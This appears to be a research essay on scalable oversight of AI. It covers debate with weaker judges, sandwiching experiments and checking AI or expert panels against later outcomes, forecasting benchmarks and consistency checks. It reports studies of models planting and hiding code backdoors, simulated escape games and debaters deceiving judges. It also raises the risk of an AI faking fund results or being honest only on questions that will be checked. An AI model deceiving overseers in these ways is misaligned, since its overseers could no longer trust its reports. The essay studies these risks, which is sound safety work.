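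The slopes Engels and colleagues found were not equal, so the gap in general ability did not determine success on its own. In the backdoor game, opponents gained more from general ability than overseers did, so a gap that is safe among weak models may not be safe among strong ones. The stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked, but not at hiding them. The pattern was reversed in debates on questions about popular misconceptions, where judges improved with general ability while the debaters' rating stayed flat, as one would expect if a more skillful liar also faces a more skillful opponent.

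This is encouraging for human judges, because people won't become much more capable while models do. If stronger debaters are no harder to judge, a human judge who copes today will cope later. But steady performance is little comfort if the judge starts out near chance. Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight of a model 400 points ahead would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, compared with 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the simulated escape. The debate figure is barely above chance, since a judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, whereas a player who acts at random almost never wins the other games.

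Those estimates already allow for help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, as Engels and colleagues call it, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. This is the natural way to extend supervision past the best humans in small steps. But every step has to succeed, so if each of five steps works 90% of the time, all five work only 59% of the time. People also can't check the later steps themselves.

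The experiment is limited evidence about superhuman systems. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, which may not resemble deception learned in training. Chatbot Arena ratings partly reflect which answers people like, and the debate questions had answers that people already knew. Extending the fitted lines beyond the best humans therefore requires the same induction as Cotra's argument, which the lines themselves can't justify.

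### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a reason to think the overall gap is the wrong thing to measure. In its version of debate, an AI model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem, so it lacks skill rather than information. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

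The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debater and judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gap in points | Gain from debate in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | 1.4 |
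| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 | 15.7 |

The top two pairs have almost the same gap, yet debate helped one a lot and the other hardly at all. With simpler instructions to the judge, the larger gain fell to 7.3 points, still well beyond what chance would explain. The third pair has a wider gap than the top two and gained nothing.

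Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the two critic-judge pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was better than the judge at solving the problems but no better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked less when they had a critic. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge did its own verification in 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic and 31% with one.

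In one successful case, a program was supposed to build a tree, a branching network of points, whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The program accepted totals that were too small. Without a critic, the judge ran through the supplied examples and approved it. The critic pointed out that a tree with three points must have a total of at least five, so a total of three was impossible. The judge checked this itself and rejected the program. In a failed case, the critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong result for an input of zero, but the judge wrongly replied that the program handled zero separately.

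In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the same experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal conclude that debate helped once the judge was above a capability threshold. Irving and Askell suspected a similar threshold for human judges. The result is evidence that the judge's absolute level of capability matters, but it is not strong evidence because the experiments covered only five pairs of models. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis.

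If the explanation is right, debate could keep working above expert level wherever a superhuman critic can reduce its objection to something as simple as the tree with three points. That is plausible for code but much less clear for a claim that a trade policy will fail in ten years, where the critic may know better than the judge and still have no objection simple enough for the judge to check.

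Developers also need to know whether the critic has an advantage on the questions they care about. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing this on a small sample of those questions with known answers, then reading some debates to see whether the judge checks the claims. Anyone can read the debates, but open questions have no known answers to test against. If a panel of experts supplies the answers, the test has the same flaw as the agreement score.

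### Giving laypeople and experts the same help

Cotra proposes a way to continue sandwiching after models have overtaken the experts. If a model picks stocks better than the best hedge fund analyst, for example, a group of analysts and a group of ordinary people would each train a copy of it. Both groups would get the best available help, including AI assistants and procedures for splitting up hard questions. If the help is good enough, the supervisors' expertise should no longer matter, so the two copies should behave alike.

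The test is useful because the method can fail it. If the analysts' copy avoids a company with doubtful accounts and the other copy buys its shares, the help has not made up for the difference in expertise. Developers can learn this without knowing how the shares will perform. They still wouldn't know which copy was right, since the analysts might be repeating a prejudice of their profession, but they would have good reason not to rely on the method yet.

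Agreement between the copies is harder to interpret. It is evidence that the result doesn't depend on expert supervisors, at least across the range of expertise tested, but it can't reveal mistakes that both groups make. If ordinary people and analysts are equally inclined to believe a confident story about a company's future, both will reward the model for telling one, and the two copies will make the same mistake about shares that are about to collapse.

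The groups may also agree because they use the same assistants. An assistant that persuades everyone who consults it will pass its mistakes on to both groups. In the extreme case, neither group contributes anything and the experiment compares the assistant with itself. Experimenters could reduce this risk by giving the groups assistants from different companies, though these would still share some errors because they learn from much of the same text. Experimenters could also reduce it by recording what each person thought before getting help. If the analysts abandoned correct opinions after talking to the assistant, their agreement with the other group would be a warning sign.

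### Where models have passed the experts

In some fields, no person is more capable than the model anymore. Go was an early example. Cotra noted in 2021 that AlphaGo Zero played better than any human and probably made moves that top players couldn't reliably recognize as good. The same is now true, or nearly true, of a wide range of work with checkable answers. Elasky and colleagues describe models that rival the best humans in such fields, and list complicated programming, broad factual knowledge and graduate-level science among the tasks they now do well. When they looked for problems for their own experiments, most existing test sets were too easy for current models or had unreliable answers.

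Models have also caught up with experts on several of the original sandwiching tasks. Cotra's plan to have software engineers grade short functions made sense for GPT-3, but the engineers would have little to add to a current model's work. There is now little gap between models and experts on the exam questions that Bowman and colleagues used in 2022, and the best model in Recchia and colleagues' study had already outperformed the clinician.

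Experts can grade work they couldn't have produced. In the study of Reddit summaries, the model wrote better summaries than the people who wrote the posts, but Cotra points out that its work didn't really exceed what the human raters could evaluate. AI can therefore outperform the best people in a field for some time while experts can still grade its work. AlphaGo Zero's moves suggest that experts may eventually lose this ability.

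Human experts have stayed ahead of models longest in fields where answers are hard to check. Elasky and colleagues report that models lag in creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, and that training in these fields still depends heavily on expert labels. But experts in these fields often disagree and get slow or ambiguous feedback. Sandwiching is running out of suitable experts in the fields where experts were most reliable. In the fields that remain, it is closer to the panel scoring it was supposed to improve on.

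Practical experience hasn't settled this question. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production. It also finds no research on how people could keep up with the volume of code and experiments that automated AI research would generate.

But researchers can test the inductive argument directly in fields where models have surpassed every human and answers can still be checked. A programming problem, for example, comes with tests that work even if no human could have solved it. Researchers could develop a method of debate using models weaker than the best programmers, then apply it unchanged to models stronger than them. If human judges suddenly began approving more faulty programs, Cotra would have the "particular reason" for doubt that was missing in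 2021. If they didn't, it would be considerably more reasonable to expect debate to keep working above expert level, though only for problems where an objection can be reduced to something a judge can check.

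## Checking panels and debates against answers known later

The tests that come with a programming problem and the result of a game of Go are both checks that don't depend on expert opinion. A beginner can learn to count territory under Go's fixed rules, so nobody needed a panel of professionals to establish that AlphaGo Zero played better than any human.

If professionals had graded AlphaGo Zero by how often it chose the moves they would have played, many of its best moves would have counted as mistakes. Its win-loss record could measure skill beyond theirs, because the result of a game didn't depend on anyone judging whether a strange move was good or bad.

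Computer-checked proofs also avoid the ceiling. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that every step follows logically from earlier ones. The program will accept a correct proof even if no mathematician understands it. People still have to read the statement being proved and agree that it expresses the theorem they care about, but reading the statement is usually much easier than following the proof.

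No score or formal proof can settle a question such as whether a tariff is wise. But the answer depends partly on the tariff's effects, some of which will eventually become known. An experimenter can therefore use later-resolving questions, which are still open when the panel and the debate produce their answers, and whose correct answers become known afterwards without relying on the panel's opinion.

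### What a layperson can check

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers how a layperson could choose between two experts who disagree. Their past records may be the best evidence, but a layperson who could tell which of an expert's past answers were right would seem not to need the expert.

Goldman replies that laypeople may be unable to judge a claim at one time but able to judge it at another. His example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether this was true. On that day, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and see. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a layperson who understands no astronomy can still infer that the predictor has some special knowledge.

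Checking a panel against answers known later avoids the regress in which checking one panel requires a second panel. It also works for AI debate. If debates about next year's steel imports keep ending in the right answer, people can notice this even if they can't follow the arguments and every steel analyst disagreed with the verdicts.

Cotra proposes using hindsight in a similar way to check how well people supervise an AI model. One stock-picking model learns from feedback by hedge fund analysts who have the best available AI assistance. Another learns from which shares went up over a year. The experimenter compares their performance, preferably on a later year that neither model has seen. If the second model does clearly better, it has learned something that the first did not learn from the analysts' feedback.

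If the two models do equally well, the analysts' supervision has probably lost little, at least for one-year stock picks. The comparison needs many shares and more than one year, because scoring by later results also credits a model for picking companies that rose by luck.

Cotra wants researchers to use hindsight to test supervision methods, but finds it "scary" to rely on outcomes alone to train superhuman models. A sufficiently capable system could tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure outcomes. For example, an AI system that controlled a fund's accounts might show the fund excellent results that never happened.

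### Recording the answers first

To test a debate against a panel, an experimenter chooses questions that will have answers by a fixed date and writes down in advance how to decide each one. "Will steel imports be lower next year than this year, according to the customs office?" is specific enough to use, but "Will the tariff work?" is too vague. The panel and the debate answer the same questions at about the same time, without seeing each other's answers, and the experimenter stores both sets until the dates have passed.

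If the answers are probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened:

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *o*ᵢ)²

Here *N* is the number of questions, *p*ᵢ is the probability given to event *i*, and *o*ᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score, so someone who thinks an event has an 80% chance can expect 0.16 by forecasting 80% and about 0.18 by forecasting 95%. For a debate, the forecast is the probability the judge assigns after reading it.

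Counting right and wrong answers is simpler and enough to show how the comparison works. Suppose a panel and a debate answer 400 yes/no questions and disagree on 80 of them. Once the correct answers are known, the debate turns out to have been right in 50 of the disagreements and the panel in 30.

| | Panel right | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate right | 310 | 50 |
| Debate wrong | 30 | 10 |

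The panel was right on 340 questions (85%) and the debate on 360 (90%). The agreement score of 80% could not have shown which was more accurate, but the outcomes of the 80 disagreements show that the debate was.

A lead of five percentage points could still be luck. McNemar's test checks this by asking how often the disagreements would split so unevenly if each side were equally likely to win each one. It ignores the 320 questions on which both gave the same answer. The test statistic is

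(|50 − 30| − 1)² / (50 + 30) = 361 / 80 ≈ 4.5

which corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.03. If the debate and the panel were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a hundred. The 95% confidence interval for the debate's lead runs from roughly half a point to nine and a half points, so the debate is probably better but may be only slightly better. A study of 100 questions would be much less convincing. If the debate won 13 of 20 disagreements, its lead would be six points, but *p* would be about 0.26.

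The experimenter should also read the 80 debates that ended in disagreement. If debate usually won because a debater found a figure that the panel had overlooked, debate will probably help on other questions where such figures exist. If the judge's reasons were poor even when the verdict was right, there is less reason to expect debate to keep its lead.

The forecasting website Metaculus already runs tournaments much like this between people and AI forecasting programs (bots). *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes one in which ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions, such as what gasoline would cost in the United States in April. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots answered during the last hour and a half, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It also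 chose the ten bots by their results on separate questions. Using the 99 shared questions would have favored bots that happened to be lucky on them.

Metaculus compares the two teams with a logarithmic score. When an event happens, the bots receive 100 × ln(*b*/*h*) points, where *b* and *h* are the probabilities the bots and the humans gave it. If the bots forecast 60% and the humans forecast 50%, the bots gain 18 points if the event happens and lose 22 if it doesn't. An experimenter could run the same tournament with debate verdicts in place of the bots' forecasts.

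### Research that has already finished

Waiting for events is slow. It is quicker to use results that are already public but too recent for an AI model to have learned in training. Bowkis and colleagues recommend using research projects that scientists completed after the model's training cutoff. These projects involved difficult judgments, such as which hypothesis to pursue, and people now know how those judgments turned out.

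Experimenters could give a model the notes, code and drafts from partway through a project and compare its next steps with the scientists'. They could also ask non-experts to solve the finished problem with AI help. This resembles a sandwiching experiment, with a research result in place of the experts. Bowkis and colleagues note that older models have earlier training cutoffs, so there is more finished research to test them on. But these models are also weaker, and success with them may not carry over to stronger ones.

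Mao's astronomy study, whose human raters agreed so poorly, tried this approach. It used papers from 2021 to 2026 to check what had become of questions generated from earlier ones. One of the first ten questions challenged a published finding that the planet HD 209458b had unusually little water. An expert panel in 2020 might well have marked the question down for doubting an accepted result, but three later analyses refuted the finding.

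All ten of those questions attracted some later research, but in the larger trial so did 73% of questions generated at random from templates. The figure was 96% for questions from a language model asked for them directly, but astronomers had answered only 15% of these, compared with 39% of questions from methods that first mapped the evidence in earlier papers. If Mao had measured only whether astronomers worked on a topic, the language model would have seemed to do very well.

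However, people still have to judge what later papers imply about each question, and the low agreement between raters shows how much opinion can affect the grading. A clinical trial would be a better test for debate, because its organizers set a numerical target in advance and the result either meets it or doesn't. Two AI systems could argue about whether a treatment will work, and the judge's verdict could then be checked against the result.

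### AI forecasters and human forecasters

Most current evidence of this kind compares AI systems with human forecasters on public events. The largest source is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and the other half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates about figures such as share prices. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the models can't have seen the answers in training because the events haven't happened yet.

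AI systems have quickly caught up with superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model was GPT-4.5, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters by accuracy. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

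Human forecasters' lead over AI has also shrunk on Metaculus. Its professionals beat the bot team by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead had fallen to 0.26 points by summer, far too small to rule out chance, though four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot. In September 2026, an AI system won another Metaculus competition, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

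These results are good evidence that the best AI systems roughly match the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months, but weaker evidence that AI is ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute says its figures fit parity better than superiority, and a test that finds no difference may have had too few questions to detect one. If AI systems pull ahead, this method can detect it.

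None of these competitions tests debate as a method of oversight. According to Hindustan Times, some of the best systems have models from different companies debate a forecast. That may improve the forecast, but it leaves out the less capable judge who has to choose between the debaters. An AI system can be an excellent forecaster and still mislead a judge, so experimenters would have to score the judge's verdicts separately.

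### Leaked and copied answers

Tests on past events are easy to spoil. The model may have read about the outcome in training, or its search tool may return an article from after the cutoff. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims that bots have matched superforecasters when the evidence comes from already resolved questions, partly because many of the studies acknowledge such leaks. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites research in which models told to forget later events still didn't forecast like models that had never learned of them.

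A leak would be especially misleading in a comparison between debate and a panel. If the debaters have read the answer and the panel hasn't, debate will be right in most of the cases where the two disagree, and the transcripts may look like superb reasoning. Experts may also have heard how a finished project turned out, which would bias the comparison toward the panel. Mao has prepared a cleaner test, with 200 astronomy questions fixed in August 2026 and to be graded against literature published from 2027 to 2030.

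Copying is harder to prevent, because the source may be public and legitimate to use. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, so a model that repeats the price will look like a good forecaster without contributing anything. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' services, but the number comes from the Forecasting Research Institute.

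Goldman states exactly when a second opinion adds something to a first. Suppose *X* believes a claim *H*, and *Y* then agrees. *Y*'s agreement is further evidence for *H* only if

P(*Y* believes *H*, given that *X* does and *H* is true) > P(*Y* believes *H*, given that *X* does and *H* is false)

A follower who repeats whatever a guru says fails this condition, since the follower agrees equally often whether the guru is right or wrong. But *Y* can hear *X*'s view first and still meet it, by looking for objections *X* missed and agreeing only if those objections fail. A forecaster who starts from a market price can therefore add information if their changes improve it on average.

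In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how many entries on ForecastBench beat the market price they saw. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than if they had submitted that price. None did reliably better once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came close.

The size of the effect is clearest on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score on which perfect forecasts score 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. The institute's baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Experiments on debate should include a forecaster that just copies the market price. If the debaters can look up market prices and the panel can't, debate may beat the panel only because the debaters pass those prices on.

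### Luck and linked events

The test in the 400-question example treats each disagreement as independent evidence, but questions often depend on the same event. Suppose the 80 disagreements concern sixteen elections, with five questions about each, and whichever side reads an election correctly wins all five. The debate's 50 wins then come from ten elections and the panel's 30 from six. A ten-to-six split is common between two equally good forecasters, and *p* rises from 0.03 to about 0.45. Metaculus gives less weight to some of its bot-only questions that are likely to resolve together. An experimenter with few independent events can do the same, but the weighting doesn't increase the number of independent events.

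Trying many methods also raises the chance that one will look better by luck. If a developer tests 20 versions of debate on separate sets of questions, and none is really better than the panel, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will appear significantly better at the usual threshold. In the ForecastBench data, Dominus counts 90 entries that might have had no real advantage or disadvantage against the market price. We would expect about two of them to come out significantly ahead by luck alone, and two did. Those two are still worth taking seriously, because other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the test.

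The winner of a single competition with hundreds of entrants was probably lucky as well as good. A developer could follow Metaculus's example by using this year's questions to pick the best version of debate, and announcing in advance that only its results on next year's questions will count.

### Questions that resolve late or only in part

The questions that resolve first are not a representative sample. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons and those that a program generated from datasets. AI systems are very well suited to the dataset questions, which involve looking up past figures and extending them. They might do worse at forecasting a new kind of diplomatic crisis, and early results would not show this.

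Human baselines also go out of date. The superforecasters' results on ForecastBench come from a single round in July 2024, and only 57 of the market questions they answered have since resolved. The institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on the questions AI systems answer today, and it acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are normally a large part of their work. To claim that debate beats a panel, an experimenter should therefore let the panel work as it usually does and give both the same questions at the same time.

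Questions that take years to resolve are a harder problem. If a question about a trade policy takes ten years to resolve, the AI systems that debated it will be long out of use, and many of the experts will have retired. Experimenters can ask about early signs instead, such as imports after six months, but a policy that succeeds at first can still fail over ten years.

Some questions have parts that never get a definite answer. Suppose a city is deciding whether to allow taller buildings near its railway stations. Within five years, anyone will be able to check whether rents fell, how many people moved in and how much longer commuters spent in traffic. But no statistic can settle whether lower rents for new tenants were worth the disruption to existing residents. An experimenter who keeps only questions with clear answers will keep the ones about rents and traffic and drop the conflict between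 the two groups, even though that conflict may be why the city wanted advice.

### From questions that resolve to questions that don't

If debate still beat a good panel on many hundreds of independent questions, with no leaks and no copying, that would refute the claim that nobody can show debate to be better than experts, at least for questions of the kind tested. But anyone relying on debate for the city's whole decision would also have to assume that its advantage extends to questions whose answers will never be known.

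Panel scoring rests on the same kind of assumption. People trust a panel on open questions because its members have been reliable on questions with known answers, and they would be trusting debate for the same reason. Sandwiching relies on a similar extrapolation from models below expert level to models above it. Outcomes give better evidence about questions with known answers, because they can show that debate does better than the panel there, but they can't directly show that it still does better on open questions.

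Recent forecasting results give some reason for caution. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won the next election. Although these closely resemble ordinary forecasting questions, AI systems did significantly worse on them in the Forecasting Research Institute's tests in about late 2025. Experts told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions in November 2026.

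Decisions usually require a causal forecast, which is harder still. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election. The conditional forecast would correctly link their victory to a bad economy, even if electing them did no harm. Treating that link as a reason to fear their policies would be a mistake, and a good record on conditional questions would not prevent it.

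Skill in one subject can also fail to carry over to another. According to Astral Codex Ten, both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year. Some experts think this is one big correlated error, not a sign of faulty methods. Others suspect that starting from historical rates, which works well in most fields, works badly in this one. If debaters and judges also start from historical rates, debate could beat a panel on questions about elections and prices but be no help on questions about AI.

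Researchers can test part of the assumption by ordering questions from most to least like the resolved ones and measuring how debate's lead changes. If debate leads by five points on one-month questions, five on one-year questions and four on three-year questions, they could reasonably expect some lead at five years. If the lead falls from five points to two and then to zero, they would have no good reason to expect one. Researchers have to make the prediction before they see the result, or they will find it too easy to explain away a decline.

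Games allow a similar test of strategic advice. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build rival civilizations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what the decision caused. Two AI systems could debate whether to attack, a weaker judge could choose, and the experimenter could play out both options a hundred times. Freeciv is much simpler than the real world, so if even there debate helped judges with ordinary forecasts but not with forecasts of a decision's effects, it would be rash to rely on it in foreign policy.

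Another option is to pay to find answers that would normally stay unknown. A laboratory that uses debate to choose between pairs of research plans could pick ten of every hundred pairs at random and carry out both plans instead of only the winner. Because the choice is random, the results would be evidence about all hundred pairs, not just the ones that were easy to check. This would be expensive, and it wouldn't work for decisions that a government can make only once.

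Random selection also guards against an incentive problem. If developers train debaters partly on outcomes, the debaters may learn to be accurate where events will expose a false claim and merely persuasive where they won't. A good record on questions that resolve later would then be misleading, because the debaters would behave differently on questions that nobody can check. If they can't tell which pairs of plans the laboratory will test, they can't be honest only about those. Random selection doesn't solve the problem for questions about fairness, because debaters can always tell that these have no resolution date.

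It also matters why debate wins. If it beats the panel because opponents expose false statistics, it should help with unresolved questions that depend on statistics. Weighing one group's interests against another's is a different task, so debate could be better than the panel at everything researchers have tested and still give worse advice. Suppose, as Irving and Askell do, that questions of value have right answers, and that advice on the tall buildings is good only if both the forecasts and the weighing of interests are right. Suppose also that debate gets the forecasts right 90% of the time and the weighing right 70% of the time, while the panel's rates are 85% and 80%. If the two kinds of error are independent, debate gives good advice 63% of the time and the panel 68%. Tests on resolved questions about rents and traffic would favor debate, and adding more of those questions would not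 reveal that it was treating the existing residents unfairly.

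## Estimating accuracy without a complete answer key

No event will show whether a debate's verdict was fair to the residents near the railway stations, and a question about a trade policy may take ten years to resolve. An experimenter can still learn something about a debate's accuracy without the answer. They can check whether its verdicts contradict one another, ask specialists whether they can rule out any of the possible answers, compare the verdicts with a source that may make different mistakes, and ask the panel's members what they know that a simple vote might hide.

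### Contradictions between answers

If a debate concludes that a new tax will raise rents, and a second debate on a reworded version of the question concludes that it won't, we can tell that at least one verdict is wrong without knowing what the tax will do. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built a general test on this idea for AI systems that people can't grade directly. A consistency check consists of two or more related questions and a rule that their correct answers must satisfy. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a World Cup must give it at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage.

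Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where the best programs play so well that no person can grade their evaluation of a difficult position. But even a beginner can see that rotating a board with no pawns and no castling rights doesn't change who is winning. The researchers rotated and mirrored 200,000 such positions and gave them to Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Its ratings of equivalent positions differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then a 0% chance after Black played the move Leela had recommended.

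Consistency checks can therefore reveal mistakes without an expert's help, even when the system is better than every expert. The mistakes were rare, though. A program that searched for contradictions found up to nine times as many of the larger ones as random sampling did.

Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts by two OpenAI models. The table shows how often the models strongly violated each rule, meaning by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

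| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Sports records and running totals move in only one direction | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional forecasts obey Bayes' rule, P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Both models are now very old, and current ones would probably do much better on the simpler rules. GPT-4 improved least on Bayes' rule, which involves conditional forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tests, AI systems were still weak at conditional questions in late 2025.

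The same approach works for some decisions that people disagree about. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant each one bail. They then changed the records and asked again. In 78 cases, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Experimenters could test debates about tall buildings in a similar way. If a debate rejects a plan that would displace 40 households and approves an otherwise identical plan that would displace 50, at least one of those decisions is wrong. This check relies on the moral judgment that displacing more households is worse when all else is equal, which nearly everybody accepts.

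Contradictions set an upper limit on accuracy. Suppose debates are used to answer 200 yes/no questions and their exact opposites, and both questions get the same answer in 40 of the pairs. Each of those pairs contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least 40 of the 400 answers are wrong, and accuracy is at most 90%. But in each of the other 160 pairs, the answers could be both right or both wrong, so accuracy could be as low as 10%. Similarly, a model that refused bail to everyone would pass the bail check even if many of its decisions were wrong.

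An experimenter can run the same checks on the panel, and a panel that often contradicts itself is a poor answer key. But a debate that contradicts itself less than the panel isn't necessarily more accurate, since it may just make the same mistakes more consistently. Training a system to pass the checks could also hide its errors without correcting them. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer each question together with its opposite, strong violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

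### Ruling out answers one field at a time

A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such partial answers to score AI systems on questions that no single expert could answer.

Their method needs multiple-choice questions with *K* options, where each option falls in a different specialist's field. For each question, the experimenter picks one of the specialists at random and asks only whether the option in that person's field is correct. A yes gives the experimenter the full answer, while a no rules out one option.

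The system's accuracy, *a*, follows from how often it chooses an option that a specialist has ruled out. If the specialists make no mistakes, a right answer never matches a ruled-out option. A wrong answer is one of *K* − 1 wrong options, and because the experimenter chose the specialist at random, each of these is equally likely to be the one ruled out. The match rate *m* is therefore (1 − *a*) / (*K* − 1), which gives

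*a* = 1 − (*K* − 1)*m*

With four options and a match rate of 5%, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%.

A ruled-out option carries less information than a full answer, so the experimenter needs more ruled-out options than full answers to estimate accuracy equally precisely. The number needed is 1 + (*K* − 2)/*a* times as large, or about 3.4 times in this example. With 16 options and a system that is right only 20% of the time, it is 71 times as large.

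Yin and colleagues tested the formula on questions with known answers. On questions from a medical licensing exam, the estimate averaged 92.67% over three runs, each with 300 ruled-out options, compared with 92.66% from the full answer key. On another set of exam questions, the average was 77%, compared with 78%, but the three estimates had a standard deviation of more than 12 points. The researchers generated the specialists' answers from the answer keys, so these tests confirm the algebra but don't show how well real specialists would do.

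Specialists' mistakes can badly distort the accuracy estimate. Suppose each specialist fails to recognize one in five of the cases in their own field but makes no other mistakes. If all four specialists reviewed 100 four-option questions, they would rule out 320 options, including 20 correct ones. A perfect AI system would choose all 20 of those correct options. Its match rate would be 20/320, or 6.25%, and the formula would put its accuracy at 81%. Suppose a second system makes the same mistakes as the specialists and chooses a wrong option on exactly those 20 questions. It would also match 20 of the 320 ruled-out options and score 81%, although its true accuracy is 80%.

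The experimenter would at least have a warning. Each question has exactly one right option, so a quarter of the specialists' answers should be yes, and in this example only 20% are. But if specialists also sometimes claimed other people's cases, the figure could return to 25%, which would remove the warning.

Partial labels can therefore show that a system outperforms any one specialist across several fields, but not that it outperforms each specialist in their own field, because the formula counts every disagreement with a specialist in that field as the system's mistake. They are also of little use for questions of value, because no specialist can rule out "the plan is unfair" the way a cardiologist can rule out heart disease. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when it is unclear what would count as the true answer.

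### When a better medical test looks worse

A medical test that improves on the current standard can look worse than it is because its "false positives" may be real illnesses that the old test missed (*Tarnished gold*, BMJ, 2012). *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives an early example, in which researchers who treat a physician's diagnosis as correct overestimate the errors in a computer's diagnosis.

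*When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, 2008) recommends focusing on the cases where the new test and the reference standard disagree, and using a "fair umpire" to decide between them. The umpire could be another test, exposure to a known cause, the later course of the illness or the patient's response to treatment. It can be imperfect, as long as it distinguishes sick from healthy patients to some degree and doesn't favor either test.

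The 400-question example shows why an umpire's fairness matters more than its accuracy. Debate and the panel disagreed on 80 questions, and debate was right on 50 of them. Suppose the experimenter never learns the answers to those questions and uses an umpire that picks the right side 70% of the time, whichever side that is. The umpire will favor debate in about 44 cases (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 30) and the panel in about 36. Debate still comes out ahead, though its lead shrinks from 20 questions to about 8.

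Now suppose the umpire learned the subject from the panel. It sides with the panel in 90% of the cases where the panel is right, but with debate in only 50% of the cases where debate is right. It is still right in 65% of all cases, nearly as often as the fair umpire, but it favors debate in only 28 cases and the panel in 52. An expert from the same profession as the panel could easily be this kind of umpire. Outcomes that become known later are usually much fairer.

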